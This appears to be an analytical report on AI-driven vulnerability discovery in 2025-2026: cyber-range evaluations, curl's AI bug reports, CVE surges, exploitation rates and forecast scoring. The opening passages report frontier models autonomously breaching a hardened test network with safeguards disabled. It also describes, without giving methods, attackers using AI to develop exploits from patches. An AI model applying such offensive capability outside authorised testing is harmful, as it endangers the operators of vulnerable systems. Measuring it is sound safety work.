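Zero Energy removed some of these advantages. The institute spent five months building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and did not deliberately leave a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that successful runs by GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models tested ideas and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

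Twelve successes in a row would happen only about one time in 20 if the true success rate were 78 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra was therefore reliable as well as capable under the test's conditions, but those conditions helped it. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so members of the public could not expect the same help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

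Results on real products were more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which models had to find zero-days in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 percent of the easy tasks, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any tasks in the highest category, "Elite". Both did better on hard tasks than on medium ones, so the labels are only a rough measure of difficulty.

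The AI Security Institute's estimates of progress were soon out of date. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete, measured by how long an expert would need, was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised that to 4.7 months. The first rate multiplies the length by 2.8 in a year and the second by 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

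The institute had said that its curve was not a prediction, so it is not judged here as one. The institute also had few tasks hard enough to measure the new models. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

After Zero Energy was solved, the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The institute had underestimated the models' capability, and he deserves credit for admitting it, but its forecast would have been easier to score if it had published a date beforehand.

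### What curl's maintainer saw

curl, a free tool and library for transferring data, runs in an estimated thirty billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has described AI's effect on its security reports almost week by week. At first many were "slop", plausible reports of flaws that did not exist. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 13 December 2025 counts two clear cases among six reports. The same letter notes that people had found all three of curl's pending vulnerabilities with AI tools. On 1 February 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for reports, partly to reduce the stream of bad ones.

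The reports improved in about March. By late May curl was receiving more than one a day, about twice the 2025 rate, and they were usually detailed and accurate. Stenberg, a curl maintainer, was spending nearly all his time on them. This was less than two years after Glazunov and Brand said, in 2024, that such tools were not ready to affect security researchers' daily work.

Stenberg also accepted an offer to have Mythos scan curl. Someone with access to the model ran it on about 178,000 lines of curl's code and sent him the report in May. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but curl's security team accepted only one, a low-severity flaw. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), he concluded that the hype around the model had been "primarily marketing", because he saw no sign that it found flaws much better than other AI tools.

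Stenberg's account is good evidence about curl but weaker about Mythos Preview in general. Developers had fuzzed and audited curl for years, and other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months, so the easier flaws were gone. The scan also did not test exploit development, where Anthropic claimed the largest improvement. Stenberg wrote that the model might do better elsewhere and that AI analysers were significantly better than any traditional ones.

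curl still had plenty of flaws left. Its June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, one of them 25 years old, and the security company Aisle had found six of them, according to Paganini (2026), in *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*. One light-hearted consequence of the flood was a "summer of bliss": the project refused vulnerability reports for all of July so that its maintainers could rest.

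In September a researcher at Anthropic used the company's OSS Scanner, a free service for open-source projects, to find a much more serious flaw. curl could keep using memory after releasing it, and a malicious server could exploit this to run its own code. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced an early release to fix it. The project had published only two other high-severity flaws since 2021.

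An attack required so many conditions that Stenberg thought a crash was much more likely than a takeover. But the May report had covered the same protocol, HTTP/2, and found no memory-safety vulnerabilities, so that scan missed the flaw if it was already in the code.

OSS Scanner's first full report on curl arrived on 5 November with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) gives the maintainers' verdicts, which can be set beside those on the earlier scan:

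| Maintainers' verdict | Mythos scan, May | OSS Scanner, November |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| Neither | 3 | 4 |
| Total claimed | 5 | 45 |

Only 11 percent of the November claims were vulnerabilities, but 91 percent pointed to something that needed fixing. The project had also raised its standard for calling a bug a vulnerability. Following the advice in one claim would have introduced the flaw it described.

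Stenberg now writes that slop reports are "practically gone" and that a high volume of accurate ones is a much harder problem. Many of the accurate reports describe combinations of settings that real users are unlikely to choose, but someone still has to assess each one. On 26 October the project began handling reports of low and medium severity in public, hoping that outsiders would share the work. He acknowledges that this gives attackers more time to use those flaws before a fix is released.

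By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. Stenberg attributes only 14 of them to mistakes that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented. Most of the others are probably errors that a fuzzer that checks for bad memory use would miss. AI tools can find some of these because they can compare code with its comments or the rules of a network protocol.

### Why forecasters expected specialised tools

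Musser and Garriott, like Schneier, expected progress to come mainly from security-specific work. None of them seems to have argued at length that specialised tools would beat general ones, so we can only infer their reasons.

The record up to 2021 favoured specialised systems. People had built AFL, SAGE and Mayhem for particular jobs, and the program that beat the best Go players could not do anything else. Language models were known for writing fluent text, which did not suit them to work where one wrong byte can ruin an exploit. The first evaluations seemed to confirm this.

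This reasoning left out how much of the work of finding a flaw consists of reading code, writing small programs and learning from errors. AI companies had strong commercial reasons to improve those skills for ordinary programming. The summary of Anthropic's assessment attributes Mythos Preview's hacking abilities to general improvements in reasoning and understanding code, rather than targeted training.

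Measurements of progress fit this explanation. Results from the research organisation METR imply that the length of software tasks models could complete doubled every 4.2 months from late 2024, close to the AI Security Institute's 4.7 months for hacking. The two groups tested different sets of models, so the similarity is only suggestive.

Specialised tools still mattered, though mostly as aids to general models. GPT-4 Turbo needed Naptime's debugger and automatic checks to demonstrate its abilities. Aisle, which combines its own AI tooling with skilled people, has found 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or individual.

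## What more discovery did to attack and defence, 2025 and 2026

curl's 81 confirmed vulnerabilities were a tiny part of a rise that ran through the whole software industry in 2026. The rise leaves little doubt that the new tools find flaws. Whether users became safer depends on how many of those flaws attackers used, and on how quickly the fixes reached the machines that needed them.

### The rise in disclosures

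The public catalogue passed 100,000 new CVEs for 2026 on 13 November, by VulnCheck's count. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares this with another counter, CVE.ICU, which had 97,664 the next morning and 48,150 for all of 2025. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google's monthly count of disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August.

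Microsoft's monthly updates grew even faster. In late 2025 they fixed about 100 flaws each, according to Krebs (2026) in *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*. By November 2026 the year's total was more than 5,100. The April and May figures below come from WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026), the June and July figures from CyberScoop, and the last two from Otto (2026) in *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday*.

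| Microsoft update, 2026 | Flaws fixed |
|---|---|
| April | 169 |
| May | 118 |
| June | 206 |
| July | 622 |
| October | 1,413 |
| November | 1,094 |

Part of the jump from June to July may come from differences in how flaws were counted. WeLiveSecurity reported 571 flaws for June, of which only 208 were Microsoft's own. *The November 2026 Security Update Review* (Childs, 2026) states that the October and November updates each contained more flaws than any previous full year. That claim fits October better than November, since earlier years had roughly 1,200 flaws, at about 100 a month.

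Browser disclosures also rose. *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) found in May that Chrome's were up 563 percent on the year before and Mozilla's 157 percent. On 3 November a single Chrome release fixed 213 flaws. Firefox 160, released a week later, fixed almost 100, about half of them high-severity.

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI-assisted searches. Anthropic's share was 442 CVEs by 9 November, or about 0.5 percent of the year's total. The rest came from many companies and researchers. On GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, no single reporter accounted for more than about 3 percent of the new reports.

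Changes in record-keeping explain some of the growth. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerability data, notes that more organisations are now allowed to issue CVE numbers, and APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also mentions structural changes in reporting. But these changes can't explain the increase at Microsoft, which has long assigned CVE numbers to its own flaws and credits AI for the rise. The additional flaws were also not all trivial. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counts about 1,300 flaws of high or critical severity from notable organisations in June, 3.5 times the monthly record from before Mythos Preview.

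### How many the attackers used

In the first half of 2026, AI-assisted discovery seemed to have little effect on attacks. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) identifies 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, compared with about 1.4 percent of flaws in general. VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list of known exploited flaws, 10 percent more than in the previous six months, while the number of CVEs grew by 45 percent. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, much as in 2024 and 2025. VulnCheck concluded that AI-assisted discovery had been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today".

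The 1.3 and 1.4 percent figures are less comparable than they look. VulnCheck calculated the general figure by dividing the number of newly exploited flaws, whatever their age, by the number of CVEs published in the same half-year. About 30 percent of the 495 newly exploited flaws had been public for over a year, whereas most of the AI-found flaws were recent.

VulnCheck's breakdown by age allows a fairer comparison. Of the 495 flaws, attackers exploited 191 before publication or within 31 days of it, and another 156 within a year. Some of those 156 were published in 2025, so between 191 and 347 of the 495 were published in the half-year. That is 0.5 to 1 percent of the roughly 35,000 CVEs published in that period. By this estimate, attackers exploited AI-found flaws somewhat more often than other new ones.

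Fourteen cases are too few to be sure, since they are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.2 percent. Finders may also be more likely to mention AI when the flaw is important. But Google's data suggest a real difference. Half of the flaws that Google thought AI had probably found let an attacker run commands remotely, compared with 26 percent of the others. Google's researchers attribute this largely to people often telling AI agents to examine the most sensitive parts of a system.

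### Google's measurable change

Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) appeared on 30 September and concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. It covers January 2025 to August 2026. Google's threat researchers rate each flaw on their own scale of risk instead of the usual severity score. These are the totals that Markovic reports, with monthly averages for the first row worked out from them:

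| | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that attackers exploited | 127 | 141 |
| The same, per month | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Exploited flaws that Google rates high risk | 28 | 75 |
| Zero-days per month | 8 | 11 |

The monthly number of exploited flaws rose by two-thirds. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) gives the growth as almost 100 percent, but may be comparing with the same eight months of 2025. Both figures are far higher than VulnCheck's half-year figure of 10 percent.

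Exploitation also nearly kept up with disclosure. Google found attacks on 0.23 percent of the flaws disclosed in 2026, which implies about 61,000 disclosures in eight months, or 7,600 a month. That is about 90 percent more than the 2025 average of about 4,000 a month, yet the exploited share fell only slightly, from about 0.26 percent. The 2025 share is approximate because it combines Google's count of attacks with CVE.ICU's count of flaws.

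Google counted 78 zero-days in 2024 and 90 in 2025, within the range of 60 to 100 that had held for five years, TechInformed reports. At 11 a month, the 2026 total would be about 132.

Even so, Google attributes the increase mainly to flaws that already had patches, and the monthly averages support this. At eleven a month, zero-days account for 88 of the 141 flaws exploited over eight months. The other 53 come to between six and seven a month, compared with about three a month in 2025 by the same subtraction. The monthly rate for patched flaws therefore more than doubled, while the rate for zero-days rose by a little over a third.

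Microsoft's November update fits this pattern, as it fixed nearly 1,100 flaws, only one of which attackers were already exploiting. Childs, of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities from researchers, warns against reading this as a fall in attacks. He argues that AI is better at working backwards from patches than at finding and exploiting flaws in software whose source code is secret. That would make patches a growing source of attacks, as Brumley and colleagues warned in 2008.

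In one case, a defender's discovery led attackers to a flaw. An AI agent from Hacktron found a serious vulnerability in BeyondTrust's remote access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within seven, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. Nobody knows whether attackers would have found this flaw by themselves, the question Rescorla asked in 2004.

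Attackers have also begun to find flaws with AI. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first zero-day exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering the exploit first.

### The second half of 2026

Later figures suggest that exploitation accelerated after June. Cornelißen reports that VulnCheck had listed 1,363 exploited flaws for 2026 by mid-November, compared with 884 for all of 2025 (VulnCheck, 2026). If the firm counted the same way throughout, it added almost 200 flaws a month from July, up from about 83 a month before. The exploited share stayed at about 1.4 percent only because the number of CVEs grew just as fast.

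The US government's list shows a similar trend. The security company Flashpoint counted 82 flaws added in the first half of the year, and the year's additions had reached 217 by 10 November.

Some of this acceleration may come from how attacks were recorded. Zero Day Clock merges several such lists, including VulnCheck's, and had only 674 flaws for the first eight months. VulnCheck would then have had to add about 700 in less than eleven weeks, which it could have done by recording older attacks in bulk. The acceleration is therefore less certain than it appears from the totals, but the reassuring half-year comparison of 10 percent with 45 is no longer a reliable summary of 2026.

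### What the counts miss

Lists of exploited flaws differ greatly even for the same six months. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* gives two of these totals for the first half of 2026:

| List | Flaws with known attacks |
|---|---|
| VulnCheck | 495 |
| Flashpoint | 239 |
| US government (CISA) | 82 |

Flashpoint also recorded an 8 percent rise in disclosures, while VulnCheck recorded a 45 percent rise. A forecaster could choose the pair of lists that suited the forecast, so following one list over time is safer than comparing figures from different lists.

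Every claim about AI-found flaws is weak on attribution, because CVE records have no standard field showing whether AI found a flaw. Cloud companies also often fix such flaws on their own servers without requesting a CVE. VulnCheck's 1,061 flaws are about 3 percent of those published in the half-year, yet Bressers thinks AI is behind most of the growth. If he is right, VulnCheck's sample is missing the great majority of AI-found flaws, and nobody knows whether attackers treat the missing ones differently.

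Recent flaws look safer than they are because attacks often come long after publication. The main AI bug-hunting programmes started only in April and May, so attackers had only weeks to exploit many of the flaws these programmes found before VulnCheck closed its count. VulnCheck's median time from publication to exploitation, which CyberScoop called an average, fell from 120 days to 80 across flaws of every age, so half of the newly exploited flaws had been public for more than 80 days. A flaw found in May and first attacked in September would count as unexploited in the half-year report.

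Some attacks go undetected. VulnCheck runs deliberately vulnerable computers to attract attackers, and it detected attacks on only 61 of the 495 flaws this way. CISA's list included 12 of those 61. Detection is especially poor on edge devices, the routers and security appliances that connect an organisation to the internet, because they usually can't run software that watches for intruders. In 2025 Google found 14 zero-days in such devices, which it defines as flaws exploited before a patch was publicly available. Google considers that number too low, and it revises its totals when old attacks come to light.

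Better observation can also raise the count of exploited flaws without any increase in exploitation. VulnCheck links much of the growth in that count since 2024 to WordPress security companies, which started assigning many more CVEs to flaws in WordPress add-ons. One of them, Patchstack, was the first to report attacks on 70 of the 495 flaws.

Finally, none of these lists counts victims. A flaw that one spy agency used against one embassy adds as much to the total as a flaw that criminals used against ten thousand companies. The lists can show that attackers are using more flaws, but they are only indirect evidence of how much harm users suffered.

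### Where the fixes are waiting

Part of the backlog now forms before maintainers hear of the flaws. Yan Shoshitaishvili, who helped build Mechanical Phish for the 2016 contest, described this at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. His team of undergraduates at Arizona State University used AI models to find about 1,000 flaws in the Linux kernel. They couldn't keep up with reporting them, because a proper report takes detailed research and a proposed fix.

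Anthropic has a similar queue. In May it announced 23,019 findings by Claude, but its public ledger listed only 1,611 and had not grown by the time of VulnCheck's half-year report. By then, 126 findings had become published CVEs, and more than 150 had passed the disclosure deadline in Anthropic's policy. Curl's maintainers accepted few of the Anthropic scanner's claims, so the 23,019 findings are certainly not all vulnerabilities. But the missed deadlines suggest that checking and fixing vulnerabilities is much slower than searching for them.

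Large software makers have coped best. Microsoft fixed 1,413 flaws in one month, and Google staff found most of the flaws fixed in a recent Chrome update, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026). Oracle's July update fixed 1,449 flaws, compared with 309 a year earlier. These companies can pay people to check reports and write patches, while volunteer projects such as curl have had to limit the time they spend on reports. Anthropic gave the Apache Software Foundation $1.5 million to help its maintainers respond, and the US government set up a clearing house called Gold Eagle in July to coordinate discovery and repair.

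More fixes don't always mean more work for the user. Someone with a Windows computer installs one monthly update whether it repairs 100 flaws or 700. This weakens Verizon's explanation that organisations have become slower because they have more flaws to deal with, at least where one update covers many flaws. Wilson (2026), in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*, also argues that the number of fixes in an update is a poor guide to risk.

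Organisations with many different products have a harder time, because they need to test each update in case it breaks something. Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET, who wrote WeLiveSecurity's account of Black Hat, fears that they will either leave more software unpatched or install patches without testing them. Verizon's figures on slow patching end in 2025, before the surge, so they can't show whether this has happened.

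The most exposed machines are often the ones that routine updates don't reach. Chris Goettl of Ivanti, which sells patch management software, told Krebs that about 40 percent of the flaws exploited in 2026 were in operating systems, browsers and similar software, where continuous patching works well. Another 44 percent were in edge devices and tools for managing or remotely accessing computers, which even a breakthrough in browser security would not protect.

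In June CISA ordered US federal agencies to set their deadlines for fixing flaws by risk. An agency must consider whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. In the worst case, it has three days to install the fix, compared with the 43-day median in Verizon's study, and must also check whether someone has already broken in. The order is a sensible response to faster attacks, but agencies may not meet its deadlines, and it doesn't bind private companies.

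### Whether the flaws are running out

Many optimists accept that the transition is dangerous but expect defenders to gain afterwards. *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (deSouza, 2026) forecast in April that developers would eventually build AI checks into their work and that code would then be "more difficult to exploit than ever". DeSouza, who runs Google's security products business, gave no date.

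Mozilla has been unusually open about its attempt to reach that point. Garrity quotes its Firefox team as saying it had worked "around the clock" since February to find and fix "latent" flaws using AI models, including an early version of Mythos Preview. Such an effort can fully succeed only if old code contains few enough flaws for the team to work through.

There is no clear sign yet that this stock is running out. Firefox is one of the most heavily searched programs in the world, and after nine months of this work, version 160 still fixed almost 100 flaws. That number doesn't establish a trend, because it comes from one release and also depends on how hard Mozilla searched. Microsoft's total fell by 23 percent from October to November, but it had also fallen from April to May, just before the largest increases on record.

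The Linux results show that the apparent supply of flaws depends heavily on the method used to find them. Shoshitaishvili's team used the 479 kernel flaws that Mythos had reportedly found as its benchmark. With earlier GPT models, the team found about 300. A better workflow raised this to about 600, and training the models on the properties of known flaws raised it to about 1,000. Anyone who had stopped at 300 because new finds were becoming rare would have greatly underestimated how many flaws remained.

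The overlap between the two sets would be a better guide. If half of the 479 flaws were also among the team's 1,000, and each side had found its flaws independently, the kernel would contain about 2,000 flaws that such methods can find. If only a tenth were, it would contain about 10,000. Defenders could fix 2,000 flaws within a few years, but 10,000 would leave attackers plenty to find for much longer.

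After the conference, Anscombe described an optimistic outcome that he admitted might be "just a dream". He reasoned that AI could eventually work through the software of the past 30 years, while developers used the same tools on new programs before releasing them. New discoveries would then come only from improvements in the models.

However, new code, much of it written by AI, could offset better discovery by adding flaws. Suppose programmers add 100 flaws a year to a program and each lasts four years on average. The program then contains about 400 flaws at any time. If better tools halve the average lifetime, discoveries jump from 100 a year to 200, then fall back towards 100 as the number of flaws in the program drops to 200. But if programmers also start adding 200 flaws a year, discoveries stay at 200 a year and the program still contains about 400 flaws, as many as before the tools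 improved.

In this example, a surge that fades is good news even if finds never drop below their old level. The surge would fade slowly, though, with the rate falling only from 200 finds a year to about 175 in the seven months after the new tools arrived. Firefox 160 came seven months after Mythos Preview was announced, and models kept improving in the meantime, so the high counts of November 2026 don't refute the optimists.

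Evidence on how quickly new flaws replace those being fixed is also incomplete. Google counted 2,076 vulnerabilities in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026, more than 1,500 of them disclosed in 2026. Half of the 2026 vulnerabilities were in frameworks for coordinating AI agents, a kind of software that hardly existed a few years earlier. Attackers have already turned to AI products, which account for 28 of the 495 flaws on VulnCheck's half-year list. These figures show that a young industry can add flaws quickly while others clean up old code. But they cover software for running AI, much of which human programmers may have written. To test the objection directly, someone would have to compare how many flaws people and AI models introduce for the same amount of working code, and how many of those flaws survive the checks before release.

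## Forecasts with numbers and dates, and how they scored

A few forecasters have given a number and a date, unlike Anscombe, whose hope that AI will work through thirty years of old software has no deadline. They mostly forecast how many vulnerabilities the public catalogue would gain in a year, or how well AI would do on hacking tests.

### Scoring a range and a probability

An interval forecast gives a range and the chance that the result will fall inside it. Leverett, Rhode and Wedgbury (2020), in *Vulnerability Forecasting*, calculate their intervals by running a model on past periods, measuring the typical size of its errors, and assuming that future errors will be similar. Suppose the model forecasts 40,000 CVEs for next year and its errors have a standard deviation of 2,500. The 95 percent interval is 40,000 ± 1.96 × 2,500, or 35,100 to 44,900.

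A single result outside the interval proves little, since a sound 95 percent interval should miss one time in twenty. If a forecaster's intervals miss much more often than that, they are too narrow. A forecaster can also avoid misses by making the intervals very wide, but a range from zero to a million is useless for planning.

Forecasters often grade yes-or-no forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. In a survey at the end of 2024, the median respondent gave a 60 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its models' cybersecurity risk rating from low to medium during 2025. OpenAI did, so the forecast scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. The forecast would have scored 0.36 if OpenAI hadn't.

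### The yearly count of vulnerabilities

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a non-profit association, forecasts the number of new CVEs each year so that security teams can plan their work. Leverett leads its forecasting.

His method from 2020 uses the delay between two steps. An organisation first reserves a CVE number for a flaw and publishes the entry later. The median delay was 51 days, though one entry took more than 17 years. Many of the CVEs that will appear next month are therefore already in a queue. If Q is the number waiting, λ the number expected to join during the period, and P the share published in time, the forecast is

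(Q + λ) × P

With 6,000 entries waiting, 42,000 more expected during the year and 80 percent published in time, the forecast is 38,400.

Leverett and colleagues reported that their one-year-ahead forecasts came within 3 percent of the true number on average. The abstract of the later published version, *Vulnerability Forecasting* by Leverett, Rhode and Wedgbury, gives the figure as 8 percent. The test that produced the 3 percent figure used 72 end dates between September 2018 and September 2020, but it amounted to only about three independent trials, because one-year forecasts that end ten days apart cover almost the same year.

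FIRST has since used other models too. The code it released as FIRST's *Vuln4Cast* continues the trend and seasonal pattern of past counts.

FIRST's forecast for 2024 was more than 6,000 CVEs too low (Quinn, *CVE Count Could Hit 100,000 This Year, Warn Researchers*, 2026). The insurer Coalition also forecast too few that year (Reed, *What's behind unchecked CVE proliferation, and what to do about it*). For 2025, FIRST forecast 45,505 CVEs, with a range of 41,000 to 50,000 (DRJ, *FIRST Releases Vulnerability Forecast for 2025, Predicting Record-Breaking Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures*, 2025). CVEForecast, a dashboard run by the vulnerability researcher Jerry Gamblin, gave a rival forecast that year, which SC Media (2025) reported partway through the year.

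In February 2026, FIRST (2026) forecast a median of 59,427 vulnerabilities for the year, and it raised the forecast to about 66,000 in June. The outcomes below come from the monthly counts in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026).

| Forecast | Central figure | Range | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition, for 2024 | 34,888 | Not given | 39,718 | 12% too low |
| FIRST, for 2025 | 45,505 | 41,000–50,000 | 47,801 | 5% too low |
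| CVEForecast, during 2025 | 46,886 | Not given | 47,801 | 2% too low |
| FIRST, February 2026 | 59,427 | 30,012–117,673 | 109,348 by 5 December | At least 46% too low |
| FIRST, June 2026 | About 66,000 | Not given | 109,348 by 5 December | At least 40% too low |

FIRST's 2025 forecast was right, and it beat two simple baselines. A forecast of no change from 2024 would have been 17 percent too low, and one that repeated 2024's 40 percent growth would have been 17 percent too high.

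By FIRST's own count, the result was closer to a miss. In Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026), Leverett said the total was 49,972 and had crossed the upper limit on 31 December, so the exact limit must have been slightly below the 50,000 announced. FIRST's published error of 7.48 percent implies a third total, about 49,200. Databases count entries differently and at different times, so a forecaster should name the database in advance.

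### The 2026 forecast

FIRST gave its 2026 range as a 90 percent interval. Its limits are almost exactly half and double the median, which suggests that the model works with percentage changes. If the model uses a log-normal distribution, as is usual for such changes, the forecast implied about a one-in-three chance of fewer than 50,000 CVEs in 2026. Yet FIRST announced without qualification that 2026 "will be the first year to exceed 50,000 published CVEs". The count did pass 50,000 in August, but FIRST had stated the forecast with more confidence than its model supported.

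The catalogue will probably exceed the forecast's upper limit. On 5 December it was 8,325 entries below the limit, and in November it had grown by an average of 574 entries a day. At that rate, it would pass the limit around 20 December and end the year near 124,000. To stay within the forecast range, publication would have to run more than 40 percent below November's rate for the rest of the month.

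A 90 percent interval normally leaves a 5 percent chance of a result above the upper limit, though Leverett put that chance at 10 percent. A result above the limit would not by itself discredit the method. FIRST also deserves credit for giving a wide range and calling 70,000 to 100,000 "entirely possible" when the previous record was under 50,000.

The mid-year revision was only slightly closer, although it had more data. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, found that the number of entries published through April was 46.3 percent above forecast, using a monthly model that gave 43,757 for the year. The count was only about 4 percent above the announced median of 59,427 spread evenly over the year. Salivio (2026), in *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*, put the 46.3 percent beside the higher median, which made FIRST's announced forecast look much worse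 in June than it was.

Gamblin then retrained his model on data up to April and forecast 65,632 entries for the year. He expected 5,326 in May, but 6,824 appeared, so his annual forecast was already too low when the press reported FIRST's revision in mid-June. He expected 5,593 in November, but the catalogue gained 17,223.

His explanation of the spring rise was sound. Most of the rise came from two organisations that had begun to assign far more CVE numbers. GitHub's entries for January to April rose from 785 in 2025 to 4,313 in 2026, partly because it was assigning numbers to old flaws that it had previously listed only in its own database. VulnCheck's entries rose from 26 to 837. Gamblin put flaws found by AI at under 1 percent of the total.

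He also wrote that AI-assisted searches would become "structurally significant" in the second half of 2026 and beyond. This was right, though he set no threshold for what counted as significant. His numerical forecast left out this effect and assumed that publication would continue as before. The main risk he named was that GitHub's backlog would run out, which would make the forecast too high.

### Why the trend held until it didn't

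Extrapolation works for CVEs because the organisations that publish them have similar staff numbers and search tools from one year to the next. As a result, the number of new reservations (λ in the queue formula) stays close to its past value. If better tools double λ from 42,000 to 84,000 in the example above, the correct forecast rises from 38,400 to 72,000. The model can't predict this increase, because its only data on discovery are the CVE numbers that organisations have already reserved.

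The queue gives a month or two of warning, so frequent updates can reduce forecast errors, but they can't make a forecast for the whole year accurate.

Leverett and colleagues acknowledged this weakness. They found sudden rises in the count around 2005 and 2017, and a smaller one in 2014, and wrote that a model could not predict such changes. To address this, they tested their models on different periods, including one that began in 2017, after the last break. This reduces the influence of outdated trends on a forecast but doesn't help predict the next break.

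The breaks can have different causes. In February 2024 the Linux kernel project began assigning its own CVE numbers, and it then issued them for thousands of bug fixes. This policy affected the catalogue much more than the software, and it probably explains part of FIRST's large error that year. In late 2026, by contrast, most of the rise seems to have come from people finding more flaws. A forecaster who looks only at totals can't tell these cases apart, though a security team should respond to them differently.

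Even a perfect forecast of the total would be a poor guide to danger. Gamblin counted a flaw as needing prompt action if it was on CISA's list of exploited flaws or if EPSS, a statistical scoring system, gave it more than a 10 percent chance of exploitation. He expected only 47 of GitHub's next 7,773 entries to meet that standard. This estimate, too, was an extrapolation from a period before Google recorded the sharp rise in exploited flaws.

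### A survey that underestimated hacking

AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, ran the survey that included the question about OpenAI's risk rating. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents. Another question was about the best score AI would reach by the end of 2025 on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional capture-the-flag contests, without hints about the intermediate steps.

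Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the results:

| Test | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, hacking | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecast for Cybench, a hacking benchmark, had the largest error. Respondents expected scores to rise by 27 percentage points, but they rose by 47. General caution about AI doesn't explain the error. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and the group's forecasts were almost exact for mathematics and too high for fixing software.

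Only a few dozen respondents explained their answers. Some stressed how hard the tasks were and didn't extrapolate the existing trend. Others thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would draw attention to the risks. The second group's mistake was about the companies' behaviour rather than the models' abilities, but a forecast of a published score depends on both.

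Staff of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, did better than most on this question. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* ranks 413 forecasters overall, with Jonas Vollmer 10th and two of the scenario's authors, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, 16th and 41st. But each of them overestimated progress on at least one other test. Their success on Cybench may therefore reflect a general expectation of fast progress as much as insight into hacking.

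The survey's median respondent gave a 60 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 65 percent for models acting autonomously, and 30 percent for biological and similar weapons. All three ratings rose. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, and their average of 0.26 is slightly worse than the 0.25 that a constant 50 percent forecast would have earned. Three questions are far too few to judge a group of forecasters, and OpenAI itself set the ratings that decided the answers.

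### The National Cyber Security Centre's assessments

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has published two assessments of how AI will affect cyberattacks, one in January 2024 covering the period to 2025 and another in May 2025 covering the period to 2027. British intelligence analysts give words such as "unlikely" fixed probability ranges, which makes these assessments easier to score than most official warnings.

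| Judgement | Wording | Verdict in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years (2024) | Almost certain, 95% or more | Too vague to score |
| Attackers will make more advanced uses of AI before 2025 (2024) | Unlikely, 25–35% | Right that they would not |
| Fully automated, advanced attacks from start to finish before 2027 (2025) | Unlikely, 25–35% | Open until 31 December |
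| AI will further shorten the time between disclosure and exploitation (2025) | Almost certain, 95% or more | Open, and on course |
| Critical systems will become more vulnerable by 2027 if defences lag (2025) | Realistic possibility, 40–50% | Too vague to score |

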